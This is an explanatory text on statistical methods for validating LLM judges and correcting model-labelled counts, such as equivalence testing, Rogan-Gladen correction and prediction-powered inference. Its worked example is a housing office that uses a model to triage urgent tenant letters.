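Averages agree more easily than individual judgements because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three LLM judges rate chatbots' answers for traits such as caution and wordiness. The chatbots' average scores from people, each typically based on 37 ratings, correlated at 0.51 with their average scores from the LLM judges. On individual answers, even the people agreed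 with each other only modestly, with reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.43. The correlation is therefore evidence that LLM judges can help compare chatbots, but not that they can replace a person in rating a particular answer.

Someone who reads that a system "correlates well with human judgement" should check whether the correlation is between individual cases or between averages. The office needs agreement on individual letters, because agreement on average doesn't help prevent the eviction of a tenant whose letter the system misjudges.

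### Tests of equivalence

Researchers often conclude that a machine is as good as people because they found no significant difference. A small study will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. Suppose the model's rate of agreement with the housing adviser is 2 percentage points lower than the caseworkers' rate. With 100 letters, the 90% confidence interval might run from 9 points worse to 5 points better. That range includes zero, but also a shortfall that the office would consider serious.

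An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The office first decides what difference is too small to matter, say 5 points. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is at least 5 points worse and the other that it is at least 5 points better. Both tests must succeed at the 5% level, which means the whole 90% interval must lie between −5 and 5. In the example, the model fails. With 1,000 letters and the same results, the interval would run from 4.2 points worse to 0.2 points better, and the model would pass.

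He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, applied this method to agreement within a group. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini, and tested whether alpha stayed about the same. They set the margin at a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people.

| Task | People in the group | Alpha, people only | Alpha, one replaced by the model | Alpha, one replaced by random labels | Margin |
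|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films | 19 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Judging whether political statements are true | 43 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The model passed on films (p = 0.004) and failed on political statements (p = 0.155). I would put little weight on either result.

The people hardly agreed with each other, and one person in 43 has so little influence on alpha that even random labels changed it by less than the margin. The calculation also uses the number of resamples as the sample size, so more resampling can make the result look more certain without any new labels. The averages hid differences between individuals. On the political statements, alpha fell by up to 2.3% or rose by up to 2.5%, depending on whom the model replaced.

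### Why several models count for few opinions

An office that doubts one model might run three and take the majority label. If each model mislabels 10% of letters, this cuts the error rate to 2.8%, as it did for three caseworkers, but only if the models' mistakes are independent. If all three mislabel the same 8% of letters, and only their remaining mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 8.1%. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring the error rate below 8%.

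Real models resemble the second case. Kohli found that nine of them were worth about two independent judges. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap between LLM judges and a different kind of system, although they had expected its mistakes to differ. They tested three LLM judges and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On 84 of the most confident mistakes made by one decision model, Jev, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if the mistakes had been independent. For the other decision model, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 48%.

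Some of these mistakes may reflect doubtful human labels. Jev made 72 mistakes on items that several people had rated, and 62 of them were on items where the raters disagreed. Whatever the reason for the overlap, combining the judges' verdicts did not significantly improve on the best single judge.

Researchers can also mistake agreement between models for agreement with people. Contreras asked 25 chatbots to describe their own behaviour. On responsiveness, their descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant and appeared on only one of five traits. Still, a researcher who checked the descriptions only against LLM judges would have thought them fairly accurate on that trait.

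### Validation without human labels

Some researchers want to avoid human labels altogether. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, argues that they are expensive, subjective and inconsistent, and that crowd workers may get them from a language model anyway. Hansen's alternative is to check whether a label contains enough information to recreate the text:

1. A language model labels a passage, for example as "negative".
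2. The model writes many new passages with that label, in a similar style and on a similar subject.
3. Software measures how similar the new passages are to the original.
4. The researcher rejects the label if the original is less similar to the new passages than they typically are to each other.

Two other checks come before the comparison with human judges. When the model labels new passages it has written, it must give each one the label it was written for, and passages written for different labels must be clearly different.

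Hansen tried this on five financial texts. All five labels passed when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-point scale, two failed because the model almost never recovered "mostly negative" from its own passages. The method also caught a real mistake, where the model had wrongly marked a bank's filing as discussing investments. In another case, it rejected a label that was clearly correct.

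Hansen acknowledges that the method can miss errors that cancel out, but considers such errors very unlikely. They seem quite likely for the office, because the same model does the reading and the writing and can make the same mistake in both. If the model confused urgency with anger, for example, it would label angry letters urgent and write angry letters when told to write urgent ones. The new letters would resemble the originals and pass every check.

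In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) make the more modest proposal of using such checks only to decide which judges are worth an expert's time. For a system that coaches dental hygiene students, they looked for missing scores, compared the judges with each other and tested whether the judges favoured related models. These checks exposed answers that had been cut short and one judge's claims that facts had been invented, which no other judge supported.

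Their rule keeps a judge if its agreement with two commercial judges is not significantly different from those two judges' agreement with each other. As DeShong and colleagues point out, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the judges are equivalent, and judges can agree and still be wrong. No dental expert has yet graded the answers. The office could use a screen like this to reduce ten products to two, then have the adviser assess those two.

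### The case for replacing the caseworkers

The office's alternative to the model is a caseworker with a pile of letters, who may be tired, may read only the first page and may judge the same letter differently next week. Decades of research on formulas suggest that a formula can often match an expert just by being consistent. If caseworkers make more mistakes than the model, rejecting the model because of its mistakes would leave more tenants without help.

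Machines compare well with individual people on some tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch had six sets of ratings in which several people rated each item. On three of them, at least one machine matched the combined human rating more often than a single rater matched the others. This comparison slightly favours the machines, since the combined rating includes every rater. The most expensive of the three LLM judges cost about $20 for roughly 5,000 judgements.

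Speed may matter more than accuracy. If letters wait a week to be opened, even a caseworker with perfect judgement will be too late to help a tenant facing eviction on Friday. A model that catches 80% of urgent letters within minutes would save most of those tenants' homes. It would also free caseworkers to telephone landlords and arrange payments, which the model can't do. Correcting a mistake in the model can improve every later decision, whereas retraining 50 caseworkers takes months.

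### The case against

Every comparison in this section depends on people who still read letters. The alternative annotator test measures whether the model would be a good substitute for one caseworker, using the other caseworkers' judgements as the standard, so a pass doesn't show that the office can replace them all. If nobody reads the letters the model passes over, the office won't notice when a change in the law makes the model unreliable.

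A model's mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose caseworkers and the model each miss 20% of urgent letters. If a tenant writes twice and a different caseworker reads each letter independently, both letters will be missed 4% of the time. If the model misses the first letter because of how the tenant writes, it will probably miss the second too, so up to 20% of tenants who write twice could go unnoticed. A model and caseworkers with the same sensitivity can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

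The tests are also too small to find the rarest and most serious failures. If ten letters in 20,000 describe domestic abuse indirectly, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing none. The model could miss every such letter and still score higher than every caseworker. Finally, a caseworker can telephone a sender whose letter makes no sense and can answer for a decision that goes wrong, but an agreement score doesn't measure either of these abilities.

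These objections matter much less if caseworkers still read every letter and the model only changes the order. Caseworkers then read a letter the model missed in its usual turn, though false alarms may delay it a little. The evidence would justify such a trial once the model matches the adviser's labels better than most caseworkers do, on a measure that gives urgent letters extra weight.

The office would need much stronger evidence to leave unflagged letters unread. In that case, it should set the margin to zero, require good results for each group of senders, and have caseworkers keep reading a random sample of the letters the model didn't flag.

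## Correcting the system's results with a small set of human labels

The office may also want to use the model to count urgent letters, for example to find out how many arrived last year or whether their share is rising. The model's own count is too high, because it flags 17% of letters when only 10% are urgent. The office can correct the count if it knows how often the model makes each kind of mistake. It can measure this with a calibration set, a small set of letters that both the caseworkers and the model have labelled.

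### Working back from the flags

Let θ be the true share of urgent letters and p the share the model flags. The model's mistakes distort the share of urgent letters in the same way as caseworkers' random labelling errors, so the same equation applies:

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Here J is the model's Youden's J. Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

If the system labels 17% of items positive, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true share of positives is (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.10, or 10%.

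Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In a simulation of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for most true values, the 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the truth, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

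Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the measured rates. An error of one point in the specificity moves the office's answer by about 1.3 points when J is 0.7, and would move it by 4.5 points if J were 0.2.

### When last year's error rates no longer hold

Suppose a new law leads many tenants to write next year with general questions about eviction. The share of urgent letters stays at 10%, but the model wrongly flags more of the ordinary ones, and its specificity falls to 0.85. It now flags 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 21.5% of letters. If the office still uses last year's error rates, it estimates the urgent share as (0.215 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 16.4% and overcounts urgent letters by 6,400.

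Caseworkers can't detect this mistake from the flags alone, because the model would also flag 21.5% if its specificity had stayed at 0.9 and the share of urgent letters had really risen to 16.4%. They could label 500 of the new letters to find out which has happened. About 450 would be ordinary, and the model would wrongly flag about 68 of them, compared with 45 at the old specificity.

### Starting from the human labels

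Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the human labels and use the model only to adjust their average. For the office, the method would work like this:

1. Caseworkers label 1,000 letters drawn at random from this year's 100,000, without seeing the model's flags. Suppose they mark 9.5% urgent.
2. The model labels the same 1,000 letters and flags 16%.
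3. The model labels the other 99,000 and flags 17%.
4. The office adds the difference between the two flag rates to the human average: 9.5% + (17% − 16%) = 10.5%.

The model flagged fewer letters in the sample than in the rest, so the sample probably contained slightly too few urgent letters, and step 4 makes up for that. But most flagged letters aren't urgent, so adding the full point is too much. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the difference by a weight, chosen to make the estimate vary as little as possible from sample to sample. When there are many unlabelled letters, the best weight is close to:

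weight = J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

This is about 0.45 for the office, which brings the estimate to 9.95%.

The method is unbiased even if the model is poor. Because the labelled letters are a random sample of the post, the model's flag rate in the sample is, on average, the same as in the rest, so the adjustment averages zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed weight. If the model is guessing, J and the best weight are both 0, so the human average is left unchanged.

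This argument fails if the labelled letters are not a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses housing price data to show that reusing a model's training data for the correction makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The office therefore can't use its 20,000 training letters as a calibration set. It also reports that every method is biased, including using human labels alone, when the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself. This could happen if caseworkers set aside the most distressing letters without labelling them.

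### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for how much each estimate varies. Applied to the office's model and 1,000 randomly chosen labelled letters, they give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin around a true share of 10% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.8 points |
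| Prediction-powered inference, no weight | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±1.5 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the model. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random sample, its estimates always vary more than even those of unweighted prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction can improve on human labels alone only if J is above about 0.71, or above about 0.86 if the true share is 10%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough, although a judge was on an easier benchmark.

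Weighted prediction-powered inference may not help much either. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as the calibration set. The LLM judges had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's share of the votes were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with weighted prediction-powered inference. By the usual formula, those 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so adding these judges did not make the estimate more precise.

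The Rogan-Gladen correction does have an advantage when the office has only old labels. The table shows the estimate each method would give next year using this year's calibration set.

| What changes next year | True share | Model flags | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered, no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters double, error rates stay the same | 20% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Specificity falls to 0.85 | 10% | 21.5% | 16.4% | 14.5% |

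Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the true share changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in this case because the old human average is out of date. If the error rates change, both methods fail. The office should use the weighted method when it has fresh random labels. With old labels, it should use Rogan-Gladen only if it has good reason to think the error rates are stable.

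When human labels are scarce, a third method accepts a little bias in return for less variation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true share and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

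### One calibration set for two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison of two systems can be badly wrong if the judge's error rates are measured on one system's answers and reused for the other. In the study, two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. LLM judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The test's answer key supplied the true labels.

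Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows estimates of this difference in points, with a minus sign where the estimate wrongly puts Qwen ahead.

| Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | Weighted prediction-powered, calibrated on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
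| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

With the shared calibration set, the 95% intervals ran from −49.3 to −19.4 for the first judge and from −34.1 to −11.7 for the second. A reader relying on either interval would have concluded with high confidence that the worse model was better. The raw differences already had the wrong sign, because both judges rejected many more of Gemma 3's right answers than of Qwen's. When two models share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels out and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. For Mistral Large, that is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. When J is positive, this correction can't reverse a wrong sign and can only make the difference larger.

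Separate calibration gave a difference in the right direction but about three times too large. In biology the values of J were a clear warning, because they were low for Gemma 3 and very different for the two models. In mathematics they looked much better (0.40 and 0.52 for Mistral Large, 0.64 and 0.67 for Gemma 4), and the gaps between them could have been due to chance. The models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, but the shared calibration set put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

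The office could make the same mistake when comparing groups of senders. In the earlier example, the model's sensitivity was 0.83 for people writing in a first language and 0.30 for those writing in a second. If 10% of each group's letters are urgent and the specificity is 0.9 for both, the model flags 17.3% of the first group's letters and 12% of the second's. If the office corrects both figures with the overall rates of 0.8 and 0.9, it estimates that 10.4% and 2.9% are urgent. A manager might conclude that people writing in a second language rarely have urgent problems, when the model is missing most of their urgent letters. The office needs a separate set of labels for each group so that it can correct each figure with that group's own rates.

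### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

The office might use an LLM judge to check the model's verdicts, hoping to need far fewer human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that there is a limit to the saving. A judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. More machine verdicts can't raise this limit. The formula also applies when the office uses its model to count urgent letters. The model's flags correlate at 0.56 with the true labels, so 1,000 human labels combined with the flags give an estimate about as precise as 1,450 human labels alone.

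If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, each human label is worth about 1.25 labels used without the judge. If it instead catches every wrong answer but rejects 100 right ones, each label is worth 1.8.

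The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each verdict. It also assumes that the human labels are a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, that the correction uses nothing about a case except its verdict, and that the judge is right at least half the time. The comparison between judge and model makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

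The limit can be higher when checking a solution is much easier than finding it, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 10. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts also helped, but only modestly. On two benchmarks, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 graded a much weaker one. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, and both have improved since then.

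Raw agreement doesn't show how many human labels a judge will save. A judge that calls every letter "not urgent" saves none, even though it agrees with the human labels 90% of the time.

### How model-made labels change research findings

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label speeches, news articles and social media posts, then test hypotheses on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often using models' labels instead of human ones changes the conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 models label the texts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared each result from the models' labels with the result from the human labels.

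The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, showed a significant effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the effects that the human labels did show and reversed the direction of another 4%. Even when they led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

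Labels that were accurate or passed the alternative annotator test could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, a set of labels scored 93% on a common accuracy measure but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This is probably because any difference in the model's errors between groups can skew a comparison of those groups, as with the second-language letters.

A dishonest researcher could try different models and prompts until one combination gave the result they wanted. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant effect. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

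These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The study also counts a result as wrong if it and the human result fall on opposite sides of the conventional 5% significance threshold. A few labels can move a borderline finding across that threshold. Errors were most common in borderline findings, but they were still common in clear-cut ones.

Correction reduced false findings but made real effects harder to detect. A method related to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real effects at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. In theory, a well-weighted correction should do at least as well as human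 labels alone. One reason the correction did worse may be that the human labels covered up to 70% of some datasets, which left little for the model labels to add.

### What correction cannot do

Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual decisions. The office may know that 10,000 of its 100,000 letters are urgent and that the model missed 2,000 of them, but not which ones it missed. Those are among the 83,000 letters the model didn't flag, and a caseworker would have to read about 41 of these, on average, to find each one.

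Correction also cannot fix wrong human labels. In the earlier example, caseworkers who read only the first page of long letters would mark 8.6% of all letters urgent instead of 10%. Both methods would correct the estimate toward 8.6%, and a larger calibration set would only make the office more confident in the wrong number. The housing adviser with the full file should therefore label the calibration letters, or at least check a random sample of them.

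### How many labels to collect, and how often

The number of labels depends on the precision the office needs. With human labels alone, a 95% margin requires about:

labels = 3.84 × θ(1 − θ) / margin²

Weighted prediction-powered inference needs 1 − ρ² times as many, which is about 69% for the office's model.

| Margin around a true share of 10% | Human labels alone | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
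| ±2 points | 860 | 600 |
| ±1 point | 3,500 | 2,400 |

The office won't know the true share or the correlation beforehand, so it could start by labelling 200 letters, estimate both and then decide how many more to label. If J is close to 0, the office should drop the model from the calculation. It should also check how precisely it can measure the model's mistakes. A random sample of 600 letters contains only about 60 urgent ones, which is enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.8 to within about ten percentage points.

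If the office wants results by group, it can label extra letters from small groups. Baumann and colleagues describe a correction that allows this unequal sampling, as long as every letter has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The office should collect a new calibration set whenever the supplier updates the model, the law changes or a new branch joins. But some changes will go unnoticed, so it should also label a few random letters every week. Fifty a week would give 650 a quarter, enough to estimate the share of urgent letters to within about two percentage points. Over a year it would give 2,600, enough to estimate the share to within about one.

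The weekly sample would also show when the model's error rates change. At a specificity of 0.9, the model would wrongly flag about 59 of the roughly 585 ordinary letters in a quarter's sample. If its specificity fell to 0.85, it would flag about 88, which is too large a rise to be chance. A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect because urgent letters are rare. If sensitivity dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, the model would catch about 46 of the 65 urgent letters in a quarter's sample instead of 52, and the office could easily mistake that for bad luck. The drop would be clear after a year, but by then the model would have missed an extra 1,000 urgent letters. To detect it sooner, the office would have to label more letters each week.
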